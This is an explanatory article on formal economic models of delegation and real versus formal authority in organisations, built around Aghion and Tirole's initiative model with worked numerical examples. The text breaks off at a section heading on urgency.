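# Formal models of delegation and real authority in organisations

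## The right to decide and control over what is decided

Delegation means leaving a decision to someone else. Economists have built formal models of authority in organisations since the 1950s. They use those that deal with delegation to study when someone with the right to decide gains by giving it up, and how far she controls the outcome if she keeps it. These models apply to companies, ministries, universities and any other organisation where one person has the right to decide and another knows more about the matter.

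A board of directors can have the right to decide while its chief executive largely controls what is decided. Suppose the chief executive wants to buy a competitor that his staff have studied for half a year. The directors receive the file a week before the meeting, ask some questions and vote in favour, as they did with his last five proposals. The board could have refused, and no rule gives the chief executive the last word on acquisitions. But his plans are a better guide than the directors' views to which companies the firm will buy next.

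Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority, and effective control over what is decided real authority. For example, a company's directors may have formal authority over an acquisition while its chief executive has real authority. Formal and real authority can be separated in this way at every level of a company. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions send up. On the same account, a country's president has real authority over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

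Concern about this gap is much older than the terms used to describe it. *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025) credits Berle and Means with the first empirical documentation, in 1932, of the separation of ownership from control in large corporations. It lists the conflicts that follow, including managers who enrich themselves at the company's expense, make little effort, spend on perquisites or expand the firm too far. Aghion and Tirole added a reason why even a fully alert board might approve every proposal. A director who knows little about the target can always reject the proposal, but if she then chooses an acquisition herself, she may well choose a worse one. As long as the chief executive is much better informed and his aims are not too far from hers, she does best to rubber-stamp his proposal, meaning that she approves it without knowing enough to judge it.

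### Principal, agent and what each can check

The models reduce such situations to two parties. The principal ("she") initially holds the right to make the decision. The agent ("he") finds, proposes or makes choices on her behalf. Aghion and Tirole's examples include a board and its management, a thesis adviser and a student, and a supranational authority and a member country.

The principal and the agent want different things because the agent gets private benefits from a project, which the principal does not share. These include perks, and Aghion and Tirole also count the skills he acquires on the job and the chance to show his ability to others, minus the effort of carrying out the project. A chief executive may prefer the larger acquisition because running a larger company improves his job prospects elsewhere, regardless of the effect on the share price.

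How much this matters depends on congruence, which the models express as two numbers. The first, α, is the share of her best payoff that the principal expects from the agent's favourite project. If the best available acquisition would bring the owners 100 million and they expect 60 million from the one the chief executive likes most, α is 0.6. The second, β, is the share of his best payoff that the agent expects from the principal's favourite project, and it can differ from α. Aghion and Tirole treat both as fixed, though they note that a principal could influence them through recruitment, training, career paths or rules that narrow what a subordinate may do.

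Hard information is information the principal can check, such as a signed supply contract or an audited balance sheet. In the simplest version of the model, she can check it immediately and at no cost. Soft information is information she cannot check, such as a chief executive's sense that two management teams will get on, so the agent can use it only to make a suggestion. This difference affects how much formal authority is worth to an uninformed principal. If the evidence is hard and one of the options would seriously harm her, she can withhold approval until the agent produces evidence that rules that option out. If the evidence is soft, she can rely only on her estimate of how closely his aims match hers.

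### Why someone must hold the right

Decision rights matter because owners cannot write down in advance what a manager should do in every circumstance. They can forbid embezzlement in a contract, because everybody knows beforehand that it is wrong, but they cannot name the company that will be worth buying in three years' time. The contract can still specify who will choose. A decision right is the right to choose among actions that nobody specified in advance.

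Herbert Simon first formalised the idea in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), which contrasts a sales contract with an employment contract. Under a sales contract, the seller promises a particular service at a particular price. An employee promises, for a wage, to let the employer choose what he will do, so the parties can put off the choice until they know more. In Simon's definition, the worker accepts the employer's authority only if the choice falls within a given set of actions, his "area of acceptance". An office clerk, for example, accepts orders to file or type but not to repaint the building. Simon derives the conditions under which both sides would rationally prefer employment to a sale, and how wide the employer's authority should rationally be. Aghion and Tirole make a related point about orders that employees find offensive, such as covering up a scandal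 or polluting a river. They think contracts or the law should protect employees from having to comply with such orders.

Simon's account makes authority depend on the worker's consent. It does not explain who decides when a contract between two independent firms leaves something out. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) argue that the owner of the relevant asset decides. They divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else, and they treat ownership as the purchase of the residual rights. In their simplest example, a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. The book sells well and a second print run would now be profitable, but the contract does not mention one. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print more. The publisher and printer can still bargain,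 and in the model they always reach the efficient outcome, but a printer who owns the press can refuse and so gets a larger share of the gain. Each side foresees this when deciding how much to invest in the relationship, so the allocation of ownership affects those investments.

The criterion differs from the usual distinction between employees and contractors. Grossman and Hart compare insurance companies that sell through their own staff with those that sell through independent agents, and find that the important difference is who owns the client list.

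Their model leaves a gap on the question of real authority because, as they acknowledge, it does not distinguish between ownership and control, and its managers all have the same information. An owner in the model knows what she is deciding. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership* raises the further objection that theories of this type assume perfect enforcement of residual rights. An asset has many attributes, and because measuring and policing them costs money, people other than the owner can capture some of them. For example, a haulage company owns its lorries, but the driver largely decides how hard to run the engine.

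Max Weber had described people in the driver's position long before, on a larger scale. Aghion and Tirole take from him the observation that the officials of a bureaucracy own none of the means of administration but may still exert substantial control over it. Their control comes from knowledge. HRM Guide's *Max Weber* quotes him as saying that bureaucratic administration fundamentally means "the exercise of control on the basis of knowledge". Weber's own definition of authority would not cover this kind of control. *The Types of Authority and Imperative Co-ordination*, a chapter from the 1947 English translation of his work, defines authority (the translators' "imperative co-ordination") as the probability that a given group of people will obey commands from a given source, and separates it from other ways of exercising power or influence. By this definition, a minister whose staff carry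 out every order has full authority, even if the staff drafted the orders. Aghion and Tirole would say that the staff have real authority. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) stresses that Weber's bureaucracy is an ideal type, a constructed model of rational administration. It therefore offers the idea that knowledge can give control over an office, but doesn't measure how often this happens.

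### Four steps of a decision

To say where in an organisation real authority sits, it helps to take a decision apart. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, distinguish four steps:

- initiation, in which someone generates proposals for using resources or structuring contracts;
- ratification, the choice of which proposals to carry out;
- implementation, the execution of what the ratifier chose;
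- monitoring, which covers measuring the performance of those who decide and rewarding them accordingly.

The same people usually initiate and implement a decision, and Fama and Jensen group these two steps as decision management. Ratification and monitoring make up decision control. They hypothesise that organisations whose managers do not bear the financial consequences of their decisions survive by giving decision management and decision control to different people. They find this pattern in large corporations, big professional partnerships, mutual funds and insurers, and nonprofits, all of which have some form of board that can hire, fire and set the pay of senior managers.

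In these terms, the directors who voted for the acquisition exercised formal authority by ratifying it. The chief executive initiated it by choosing which target to show the board and which to leave out. If the directors know only what is in his file, initiating the deal gives him most of the real authority. Fama and Jensen's account of boards gives some grounds for expecting this. They argue that inside managers are naturally the most influential board members because they have specific information, meaning detailed knowledge that is costly to pass on. They also think it natural for these managers to nominate the outside directors when internal control works well.

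Fama and Jensen interpret the compliant board differently. They expect that a chief executive who seems to dominate the board has more often learned to work with the control system than to suppress it, and they point out that the financial press regularly reports boards removing such executives. Boards also seek information from managers below the chief executive. The two interpretations are hard to tell apart from outside, because a chief executive who knows what the board would reject will not propose it, so a board that is firmly in charge may still approve every proposal. Aghion and Tirole concede that anyone who measures real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates must correct for the proposals that subordinates censored themselves. Fama and Jensen's evidence does not settle the matter either. They find similar control devices in very different organisations,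 which is some reason to think the devices are useful, but this does not show how much the people who ratify decisions understand.

### Can a boss give a decision right away?

So far the principal has kept the right to decide but has had little control over what is decided. She might instead hand the right over, but whether she can do so inside a firm is disputed.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal may grant the agent formal authority, after which he picks his preferred project and she cannot overrule him. They state that this covers an employee with an irrevocable contractual right to make a particular decision. In their view, contracts, corporate charters, custom and the law all create such rights. Their leading example is the corporation, where directors have wide powers and shareholders keep formal authority over only a few matters, such as mergers, changes to the charter and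 the election of directors.

The economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy hold that decision rights within a firm are "loaned, not owned". On this view, the boss can always reverse a subordinate, so she keeps formal authority whatever she has announced. Delegation is therefore informal and lasts only as long as she keeps her word. To transfer the right for good, she would have to move the decision out of the firm, for instance by selling the division. Grossman and Hart similarly argue that an owner who buys another company cannot commit to intervening in it only selectively. Residual rights are by definition powers that nobody could list in advance, so she cannot sign them away in an enforceable contract.

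The security of a delegated right depends largely on whether anyone other than the boss will enforce it. Shareholders who dislike a board's decision can elect new directors, but charter and statute prevent them from taking the decision themselves. Weber wrote in *Bureaucracy* that permanent offices with fixed jurisdiction are the historical exception. The rulers of the ancient Orient and of the Mongolian empires carried out their most important measures through personal trustees, companions and court servants. A division head whose superior has told him to choose his own suppliers is closer to the court servant, because even with the promise in writing, he can lose the job that carries the right. For such everyday grants, "loaned" seems the better description, and Aghion and Tirole's irrevocable right fits best where law or a charter protects the holder.

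Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate case, contingent delegation, in which the agent may act without approval and the principal can stop him later, but only with some difficulty or expense. For example, a legislature can remove a president only through impeachment, and investors who displace a management team through a takeover may have to pay a premium or a golden parachute. A principal who faces such obstacles will let a mildly disappointing choice stand but reverse a very bad one.

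### Reasons to delegate

A principal who delegates a decision loses some control over it, because the agent will sometimes choose what suits him rather than the principal. The literature describes several separate benefits to weigh against this loss.

Among the reasons to delegate, Fama and Jensen emphasise better information. In a complex organisation, the knowledge that matters is spread among many people and hard to transfer, so it is easier to let the people who have it decide than to pass it to someone else. Complexity in this sense has little to do with size. A small research university is complex, while a very large mutual fund may not be, because a few people there know everything relevant.

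Delegation can also change how much the agent knows. Finding and understanding good options takes effort, which Aghion and Tirole call initiative, and an agent who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to make that effort. Aghion and Tirole note that Du Pont and General Motors officially justified giving responsibility to their divisions by the need for more initiative lower down. By the same reasoning, a principal should keep the decisions she already understands well from experience, since the agent's effort adds little there.

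An agent may value control for its own sake. Aghion and Tirole give the examples of clothing, hairstyle and life outside work, where delegation hardly affects anyone's effort but matters a good deal to whether a person will take the job. An employer who leaves these choices to the worker can pay a lower wage or claim authority over something else in return. By this reasoning, a principal should delegate decisions that matter little to her and much to the agent. Aghion and Tirole find this broadly consistent with corporate practice, in which headquarters has traditionally kept control of advertising, union bargaining and long-term investment and left purchasing and manufacturing to the divisions. They add that only more thorough studies could be conclusive.

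Finally, delegation saves the principal time. Her attention is scarce, but accounting systems don't record it as a cost, so a project she supervises looks more profitable than it is. Aghion and Tirole infer that headquarters should require a higher rate of return from the activities it runs itself than from those it delegates.

The boss can get some of these gains without giving up the right to decide. A board can use its chief executive's knowledge, and spare itself the reading, by approving his proposals while remaining free to refuse them. His initiative is harder to secure this way, because he will put six months into a proposal only if he expects it to be approved. The same problem arises with a recruit who accepts lower pay in exchange for control over his own work. Both men have to judge whether the boss will leave their choices alone once she dislikes one of them. If she can take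 the right back, that depends on what she would lose by doing so.

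## The trade-off between initiative and control

In their basic model, Aghion and Tirole assume that a principal who gives the agent the right to decide cannot take it back. They compare this principal with one who keeps the right, given the same agent and projects. The transfer changes how hard each side searches for a good project and, when both have found one, whose preferred project they carry out.

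### Timing and payoffs

A principal hires an agent to find a project and carry it out. There are at least three possible projects, which at first look identical to both parties. Each project would bring the principal some profit and the agent some private benefit, while doing nothing brings both zero. At least one project would be so bad for the principal, and at least one so bad for the agent, that neither would choose at random. So an agent who has learned nothing admits it instead of recommending a project at random, and a principal who has learned nothing never launches a project on her own.

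Let B be the principal's profit from her favourite project and b the agent's private benefit from his. She expects αB from his favourite and he expects βb from hers, where α and β measure the congruence of their interests. In one simple case, only two projects are worth considering, and each party gets the full payoff, B or b, from one of them and nothing from the other. Both α and β then equal the probability that the same project is best for both parties.

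Events follow this order:

1. The principal offers a contract that gives formal authority over the choice either to herself or to the agent.
2. Each of them privately gathers information about the candidates.
3. The one without formal authority tells the other as much of it as he or she likes.
4. The one with formal authority picks a project, or none.

If the agent puts in effort e, at a personal cost g_A(e), he learns the payoffs of every candidate with probability e and otherwise learns nothing. The principal likewise learns everything with probability E, at a cost g_P(E). Both costs rise at an increasing rate as the probability of learning rises. The two investigate at the same time, but Aghion and Tirole get essentially the same results when the principal starts only after the agent has reported.

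The agent's wage is constant. Aghion and Tirole justify this by assuming either that he is too risk-averse for a bonus to motivate him or that no contract can refer to the principal's profit. Since he does not respond to money, a principal who has given up the right to decide cannot pay him afterwards to switch to the project she prefers.

When the principal keeps the right, the two parties' expected payoffs are

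(1) u_P = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

(2) u_A = Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

The principal is informed with probability E, in which case she picks her own preferred project, whatever the agent suggests. Otherwise, with probability 1 − E, she knows nothing and approves the agent's proposal if he is informed.

When she delegates, they become

(3) u_P = eαB + (1 − e)EB − g_P(E)

(4) u_A = eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g_A(e)

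Now the agent picks his favourite whenever he is informed. If only the principal is informed, she suggests her favourite and he carries it out, because βb is better for him than nothing.

The model assumes that nobody can describe the projects in a contract beforehand. In an earlier discussion paper, Aghion and Tirole assumed that the projects could be described. Even then, under weak conditions and as long as the agent does not respond to money, the best complete contract amounts to giving one party the authority to choose, possibly by lottery.

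### Why the agent works harder and the principal less

Each party increases effort until a little more of it would cost as much as it brings in. If g_P′ and g_A′ stand for the cost of that last bit of effort, a principal who keeps the right and her agent choose E and e so that

(5) (1 − αe)B = g_P′(E)

(6) (1 − E)b = g_A′(e)

After delegation the conditions are

(7) (1 − e)B = g_P′(E)

(8) (1 − βE)b = g_A′(e)

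The left sides of (6) and (8) give the agent's gain from becoming informed. If the principal has kept the right to decide, his information helps him only when she has none, which happens with probability 1 − E. If he has the right, he can always act on what he knows. His gain is still less than b, because if he had stayed uninformed, she would have suggested her favourite with probability E and he would have received βb without any work. But β is at most 1, so (1 − βE) is at least as large as (1 − E), and he works harder.

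Delegation weakens the principal's incentive to become informed. While she keeps the right to decide, becoming informed gives her B instead of the αB she would have received from the agent's proposal, if he had one. After delegation, her information matters only when the agent has found nothing, so she investigates less, which in turn encourages him to work more. If their aims were identical, with α and β both equal to 1, (5) would be the same as (7) and (6) the same as (8), and it would make no difference who held the right to decide.

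When the principal delegates a decision to encourage the agent's initiative, she gives up some control. Aghion and Tirole point out that she loses real as well as formal authority. She can no longer reverse the agent's choice, and because she investigates less, she less often knows what she would have chosen herself.

### A worked example

Aghion and Tirole give no numerical example, so this one is a new calculation from their equations, with B = b = 1, g_P(E) = E² and g_A(e) = 0.625e². The marginal cost of effort is then 2E for the principal and 1.25e for the agent. Aghion and Tirole also assume that neither party would choose an effort of 1, which would make becoming informed certain. The cost functions used here do not guarantee this, but both efforts stay well below 1 in the example.

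Let α = β = 0.8. If the principal keeps the right, the steps are:

- Condition (6) gives 1 − E = 1.25e, so e = 0.8(1 − E).
- Condition (5) gives 1 − 0.8e = 2E. Substituting for e turns this into 0.36 = 1.36E, so E ≈ 0.265 and e ≈ 0.588.
- By (1), her payoff is 0.265 + 0.735 × 0.588 × 0.8 − 0.265² ≈ 0.54.

If she delegates:

- Condition (8) gives 1 − 0.8E = 1.25e, so e = 0.8 − 0.64E.
- Condition (7) gives 1 − e = 2E. Substituting for e turns this into 0.2 = 1.36E, so E ≈ 0.147 and e ≈ 0.706.
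- By (3), her payoff is 0.706 × 0.8 + 0.294 × 0.147 − 0.147² ≈ 0.59.

The principal does better by delegating. The table also gives the results for lower congruence. Its fifth column shows the agent's real authority when the principal keeps the right to decide. This is (1 − E)e, the probability that the agent is informed and the principal is not.

| α = β | E if she keeps the right | e if she keeps it | Her payoff if she keeps it | Agent's real authority if she keeps it | E if she delegates | e if she delegates | Her payoff if she delegates |
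|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.24 |

At 0.5 the principal does equally well whether she delegates the decision or keeps it. At 0.3 the agent works hardest of all once he has the right to decide, but the project he picks is worth so little to her that she should keep the decision. Different cost functions would move the break-even point.

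At a congruence of 0.8, a principal who keeps the right to decide chooses the project herself in 26 per cent of cases. In 43 per cent, she has found nothing and the agent's proposal goes through. In the other 30 per cent, neither has found anything and no project goes ahead. The agent therefore determines the project more often than the principal does, although she has all the formal authority. At a congruence of 0.3, the agent's share falls to 26 per cent and the principal's rises to 43 per cent. She investigates more because she trusts his preferences less, and he investigates less because he expects her to overrule him more often.

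### Why a boss can gain by knowing less

A principal can be worse off for being good at investigating, because the agent works less when she is likely to be informed. Suppose she keeps the right to decide at a congruence of 0.8, but her cost of investigating doubles to 2E², perhaps because she has taken on a second company. Her probability of becoming informed falls to 0.11, the agent raises his effort from 0.59 to 0.71, and her payoff rises from 0.54 to 0.59. At a congruence of 0.3, the same doubling reduces her payoff from 0.32 to 0.27. Aghion and Tirole call the effect ambiguous in general. A principal who finds it harder to investigate has to endorse more projects she would not have chosen, but she also has more proposals to endorse.

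She cannot get this benefit simply by deciding to look less, because she would not keep to that decision. If she could bind herself not to look at all, then at a congruence of 0.8 the agent's effort would rise to 0.8 and she would receive 0.64, more than she gets by delegating. But with the agent working that hard, a little investigation would take her almost no effort and would sometimes let her replace his project with a better one. He expects her to look, so he puts in less effort. A chair who promises the chief executive that she will not study his acquisition plans has the same problem if nothing prevents her from opening the file.

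Delegation removes much of the principal's temptation to gather information, because she has less use for it if she cannot overrule the agent. A heavy workload can have the same effect while leaving her the right to overrule the agent.

### Giving the right to whoever values it more

The argument that an agent will accept lower pay in return for control holds even if delegation has no effect on anyone's effort. Aghion and Tirole call this the participation view of delegation, because it concerns what the agent must receive to take part, and they call the argument about effort the incentive view.

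To isolate the participation view, they hold both efforts fixed and let the principal divide up several independent decisions. Formal authority over a decision matters only when both parties are informed, which happens with probability Ee. If only one of them knows anything, that party's favourite goes through under either arrangement. When both are informed, keeping the right gains the principal (1 − α)B and costs the agent (1 − β)b. She should therefore keep a decision if

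(9) b(1 − β) / [B(1 − α)] < 1/μ

and delegate it if the left side is greater than 1/μ. Here μ is the profit she would gain if the agent were willing to take the job for one unit less of utility. The harder it is to attract him, the larger μ becomes and the more decisions she hands over. The probability Ee multiplies both the gain and the cost, so it cancels out, and the rule does not depend on how well informed either party is.

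Suppose headquarters is choosing which decisions to delegate to a division manager, and μ = 1. For advertising, let B = 10, α = 0.4, b = 2 and β = 0.5. The right to decide is worth 6 to headquarters and 1 to the manager, so headquarters should keep it. For purchasing, let B = 2, α = 0.9, b = 1 and β = 0.4. The right is worth 0.2 to headquarters and 0.6 to the manager, so the manager should have it. Headquarters loses little by delegating purchasing because the stakes are small and the manager's preferred supplier is nearly as good for the firm as the one headquarters would choose.

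The worse the agent expects to do without a decision right, the more he would give up to get it. In the worked example, at a congruence of 0.3, delegation raises the agent's own payoff from 0.26 to 0.41. At 0.8, it leaves his payoff almost unchanged, at about 0.43, because he already expects to do quite well from the principal's choices and she searches less once he has the right. A principal who offers such an agent a decision right instead of part of his salary should expect to save very little, though she may still delegate to increase his effort.

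### Where the two arguments agree

Both arguments imply less delegation when β is high, that is, when the agent can trust the principal to choose something he will like. On the participation view, he would then pay little for the right. On the incentive view, an agent who holds the right has less reason to search when β is high, because if he finds nothing, the principal's suggestion will suit him nearly as well. If α stays at 0.8 in the worked example and β falls to 0.2, the principal's payoff from delegating rises from 0.59 to 0.64. Her payoff from keeping the right stays at 0.54, because β does not appear in (1), (5) or (6). There is an exception if E is higher than α, since a principal who has delegated would then prefer the agent to know nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that she might as well keep the right in that case.

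According to (9), a principal should keep decisions with a large B, meaning those that matter a lot to her. Under the incentive view, the effect of a larger B is ambiguous. It makes losing control more harmful to her, but it also makes her investigate more if she keeps the right to decide, which further discourages the agent. Aghion and Tirole say the effect of α is also ambiguous, even though delegation did better at high congruence in the example. Under the participation view, a principal clearly has more reason to delegate to an agent whose aims are close to hers.

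The incentive and participation views also differ on information. On the participation view, (9) implies that a change in how much headquarters knows should have no direct effect on which decisions it delegates. On the incentive view it should, because the agent's initiative is worth less to a principal who is already informed. Aghion and Tirole infer from this that a firm should be more willing to leave a change to its divisions when the change is new than when it copies others, since headquarters can learn about an imitation from other firms or from its own units. They describe the evidence for this as weak, but the difference suggests a way to tell the two views apart in practice. If a firm takes a decision back after installing a better reporting system, and the stakes on both sides are the same as before, only the incentive view can explain it directly.

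A principal can also give the right to decide to a third person whose aims lie between hers and the agent's. Owners often leave restructuring, layoffs and discipline to managers. Aghion and Tirole suggest that workers expect a manager to hurt them less than an owner would, and so are more willing to join the firm and show initiative. The owner gives up less control than if she let the workers decide.

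### When the agent keeps quiet

So far the agent has started out knowing nothing. But a chief executive may know from the outset that only the companies in one region are worth considering for an acquisition. Aghion and Tirole ask whether he will tell the board. If he does, the directors can investigate with less effort, and they will probably learn more.

They let κ stand for how much of this prior information he passes on. In equilibrium, a higher κ means a higher E. For an agent who does not have the right to decide, the effect on his payoff is

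(10) du_A/dκ = (β − e)b × dE/dκ

If the principal becomes informed, the agent gets βb from her favourite project. If she stays uninformed, he has a chance e of getting b from his own. He therefore gains by telling her only if β is greater than e. In the worked example, he would volunteer the information when congruence (β) is 0.8 and e is 0.59, but withhold it when congruence is 0.3 and e is 0.45.

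The condition implies that, for a given β, an agent who is more likely to find a good project himself has more reason to withhold information from the principal. The best-informed subordinates may therefore report the least, and they can do this without lying.

The calculation is different for an agent who has the right:

(11) du_A/dκ = (1 − e)βb × dE/dκ

Under delegation, the agent never loses by disclosing. If he finds a project, he carries it out, and if he finds nothing, he benefits from whatever the principal has found. In this simple version of the model, delegation therefore leads to at least as much disclosure as when the principal keeps the decision right, and to more when their aims are far apart.

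Aghion and Tirole qualify the result in two ways. If passing on what he knows takes effort, an agent who has the right to decide and is almost sure to find a project himself may not bother. A subordinate with similar aims might still make the effort, because he wants his boss to choose well. They also doubt that disclosure would always help an independent agent who responds to money. He might hide that he and the principal want the same project, so that she pays him to choose it.

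### Does closer supervision always discourage effort?

Economists had usually expected agents to behave better the more their principals checked on them. In models of monitoring, both sides know beforehand what counts as misconduct, such as a borrower defaulting although he could pay, a taxpayer cheating, or a manager embezzling. Rantakari (2010), in *Employee Initiative and Managerial Control*, observes that this older literature had no role for the allocation of authority, because it assumed that the manager already knew which tasks the employee should do.

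In the model of Aghion and Tirole, nobody knows the right project in advance, and the principal puts effort into finding it. The more she finds out, the less the outcome depends on the agent's work, so he works less when she investigates more. This gives her a strategic reason to limit her own investigation.

Evidence that monitoring works is consistent with this if the employer could specify the right behaviour. *Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships* analyses a field experiment in which an auto-repair firm gave its mechanics detailed checklists and monitored whether they used them. Revenue was 20 per cent higher, roughly what the firm could have achieved by raising the mechanics' commission by 10 per cent. The firm could write down what it wanted the mechanics to do, which a board cannot do for an acquisition that nobody has identified yet. Workers also differ in how they respond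 to being watched. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment that varied how closely an employer monitored its staff. A significant fraction behaved like "rational cheaters", who shirk more when they are monitored less, but a substantial proportion did not respond. The difference was related to how well employees thought the employer treated them in general, which neither the monitoring models nor the initiative model takes into account.

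Many jobs include some tasks that need initiative and others that need close control. A board can strictly audit its chief executive's expense claims without weakening his interest in finding good acquisitions, as long as the auditors do not also choose the targets.

### A case in which delegation makes the agent lazy

A referee asked Aghion and Tirole whether delegation might reduce effort even within their own model. It can if the agent already knows of a project that he would enjoy and that would harm the principal. Call his benefit from it b_A, and suppose that this is more than the βb he would get from her favourite. If he has the right and finds nothing better, he can always fall back on this project. Looking for his true favourite now gains him only b − b_A, so condition (8) becomes

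(8′) b − b_A = g_A′(e)

With the costs used above, a congruence of 0.5 and b_A = 0.6, the agent's effort after delegation is 0.32. It was 0.75 without the fallback, and it would be 0.50 if the principal kept the right to decide. The principal is worse off both because the agent searches less and because he picks the harmful project whenever his search fails. For example, a chief executive with full control over acquisitions might buy a glamorous company he has wanted for years without ever studying the alternatives.

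Aghion and Tirole reply that a sensible contract would deal with this. If both sides know the harmful project's payoffs in advance, the contract can exclude it. If they learn the payoffs only later, the contract can give the principal a veto for such cases. Either way, they say, delegation again raises the agent's effort.

Placing limits on delegation is a convincing safeguard when someone can name the danger, as with a rule against buying companies in which the chief executive owns shares. It is less convincing when only the agent knows about his fallback, because the principal then cannot write a rule against it into the contract. A veto helps only if she learns how the project would affect her in time to use it, and that takes some of the effort that delegation was meant to save. The argument for full delegation therefore supports only delegation within limits, and it is weaker where the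 limits are hard to draw.

### Competing and collaborating with the boss

Later models change what the principal contributes, which changes how her involvement affects the agent. In the basic model, the agent cannot improve on the principal's favourite project once she has found it. In Rantakari's model, he can compete with her. The manager (the principal) and the employee (the agent) can each come up with an idea and put effort into making it more valuable to the manager, to the employee or to both. The manager then picks the idea that is better for her.

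If the manager has no ideas of her own, the employee works only on his pet projects, since he knows she will approve them for lack of an alternative. Once she starts to produce ideas, he has to offer something she will prefer to hers, and moderate competition makes him work harder. If she does too much, he sees little chance of winning and gives up. The organisation does worst at an intermediate level of involvement, where she does enough to discourage him but not enough to have strong ideas herself.

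Rantakari finds that a manager should never formally delegate to an employee who is at least as efficient as she is at generating ideas, because an employee with the right to choose would have no reason to consider what she wants. Rantakari's published version (2012) concludes that initiative is highest when the manager keeps formal authority and has some limited involvement. In *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (2016), Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani model advice and likewise find that a decision-maker can do better by keeping the right to decide if the expert's bias is small, because the expert may then gather more information than she would have gathered herself.

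These results do not show that Aghion and Tirole made a mistake. In their model, the agent decides only how hard to look for a project that already exists, so the threat of a rival idea cannot make him look for one that the principal would like better. This seems a fair description of a chief executive choosing among a few known takeover targets. Competition with the principal could more plausibly improve the proposals of a designer or a researcher, who can make a proposal better by working on it for longer.

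A principal's scrutiny may also increase an agent's initiative. In Orzach and Quist's *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* (2024), the agent looks for an idea, and the principal then investigates what it would be worth to each of them. Without further information, both would go ahead with it. Suppose that a designer's ideas are equally likely to be good for both him and his boss, bad for both, or good for him alone. He would lose 2 from an idea that is bad for both and gain 1 from an idea that is good for him alone. A well-informed boss rejects both of these kinds. Her scrutiny prevents a loss of 2 as often as it denies him a gain of 1, so he has more reason to come up with ideas when he expects her to look closely. If he gained 3 instead from ideas that are good for him alone, her scrutiny would leave him worse off, and he would work less.

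Delegation affects the designer's effort in two ways. It lets him decide which ideas to drop, but it also gives the boss less reason to investigate them. Orzach and Quist assume that the costs of investigation are quadratic and that each side gains on balance from the other's rejections. They show that the designer then works harder under a boss who keeps the right to decide if her way of rejecting ideas suits him better than his would suit her.

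Orzach and Quist use Apple under Steve Jobs as an illustration of their model rather than a test of it. Jobs once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one. Apple's designers often described his interventions as motivating. He noticed flaws they had missed, and he wanted beautiful products as much as they did. Orzach and Quist argue that if he had rejected good designs to save money, the same attention to detail would have made him a micromanager.

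As in the older theory, a principal in Orzach and Quist's model delegates only when this makes the agent work harder, since otherwise she would lose control and get nothing in return. A researcher who studied only firms that had chosen to delegate would therefore tend to find that delegation motivates people, even if it would have the opposite effect in the firms whose managers are most involved.

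## How a subordinate gains control when the boss keeps the last word

A principal may keep the right to decide because an agent who held it could sometimes do her serious harm, but the agent can still control most of the decisions. In the initiative model, he controls a decision whenever he has found a good project and she has found nothing, so anything that makes him learn more, or her learn less, adds to his control. Aghion and Tirole identify several such influences within the organisation, including how many people she supervises, how much time she has, how she pays him and how many other superiors he answers to. The losses she would suffer by overruling him can also protect his choice, even when she knows that she would have preferred another.

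### Overload

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a firm does best when it takes on more units than its head can profitably supervise. Critics of the large conglomerates of the 1960s often argued that headquarters had taken on too many units and could neither understand nor influence their strategy.

Suppose that a principal supervises m identical agents who work on separate tasks. Each agent costs her a fixed amount f, and her cost of investigating depends on the total, mE, where E is her probability of becoming informed about any one task. Her payoff is

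(12) u_P = m[EB + (1 − E)eαB − f] − g_P(mE)

Let R stand for the expression in square brackets, her revenue per agent. When m rises, her attention is spread more thinly, so E falls and each agent works harder. The effect on her payoff is

(13) du_P/dm = [R − E g_P′(mE)] + m(1 − E)αB × de/dm

The change in E does not appear separately, because the boss has already chosen E so that a small change would not affect her payoff. The first term is what one more agent brings in, minus the cost of supervising him, if everybody works as hard as before. The second term is positive, and is the value of the extra effort that all the agents make once she has less time for each of them. At the best team size the two terms add up to zero, so the first must be negative, which Aghion and Tirole call overload. The last agent she hires costs more than he brings in, but she hires him because having him leaves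 her less time to supervise the others, and they work harder as a result.

The earlier example, with a congruence of 0.8, illustrates the effect if each division costs the principal 0.5. With one division she earns 0.54 before this cost, a profit of 0.04. Adding a second in effect doubles her cost of investigating each one, which, as calculated earlier, raises the division managers' effort from 0.59 to 0.71. The second division therefore adds 0.65, a net gain of 0.15. If effort had stayed at 0.59, it would have added only 0.47, less than it costs. With these cost functions every further division would also be profitable, so the example shows why she expands but not where she should stop.

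If the last agent hired loses the boss money, she might do better to hire fewer people and play golf in the time she saves. Aghion and Tirole agree that she would if she could commit herself to it, but they argue that her agents wouldn't believe a promise to review their work less. The cost function g_P already includes the value of everything else she could do with her time, so she would leave the golf course to read any file that was worth more to her. With a large team, an hour spent on one agent's file is an hour lost for the others, whatever she promises. This commits her to reviewing each agent less, but only as long as the agents expect the team to stay large.

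A growing firm faces the same choice over time. If it hires quickly, its head is always overloaded and loses control. If it grows slowly, she becomes experienced at supervising the people she has, which discourages them.

The result that a larger team raises initiative assumes that the boss divides her attention equally among her agents. The model also allows her to watch a few agents closely, who then show little initiative, and ignore the rest. Aghion and Tirole exclude these outcomes by assuming that she cannot easily shift her effort from one agent to another. They also assume throughout that scrutiny discourages initiative. In Orzach and Quist's model, scrutiny sometimes encourages it. A larger team would then lower initiative, and the boss would become what they call an absentee manager, who demotivates people by being too little involved.

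Overload also matters when a court decides whether a superior should pay for harm a subordinate has done to an outsider. Aghion and Tirole report growing support among legal specialists for making directors, parent companies and creditors more liable if they oversee fewer activities, since they then have more real authority over each.

### Urgency

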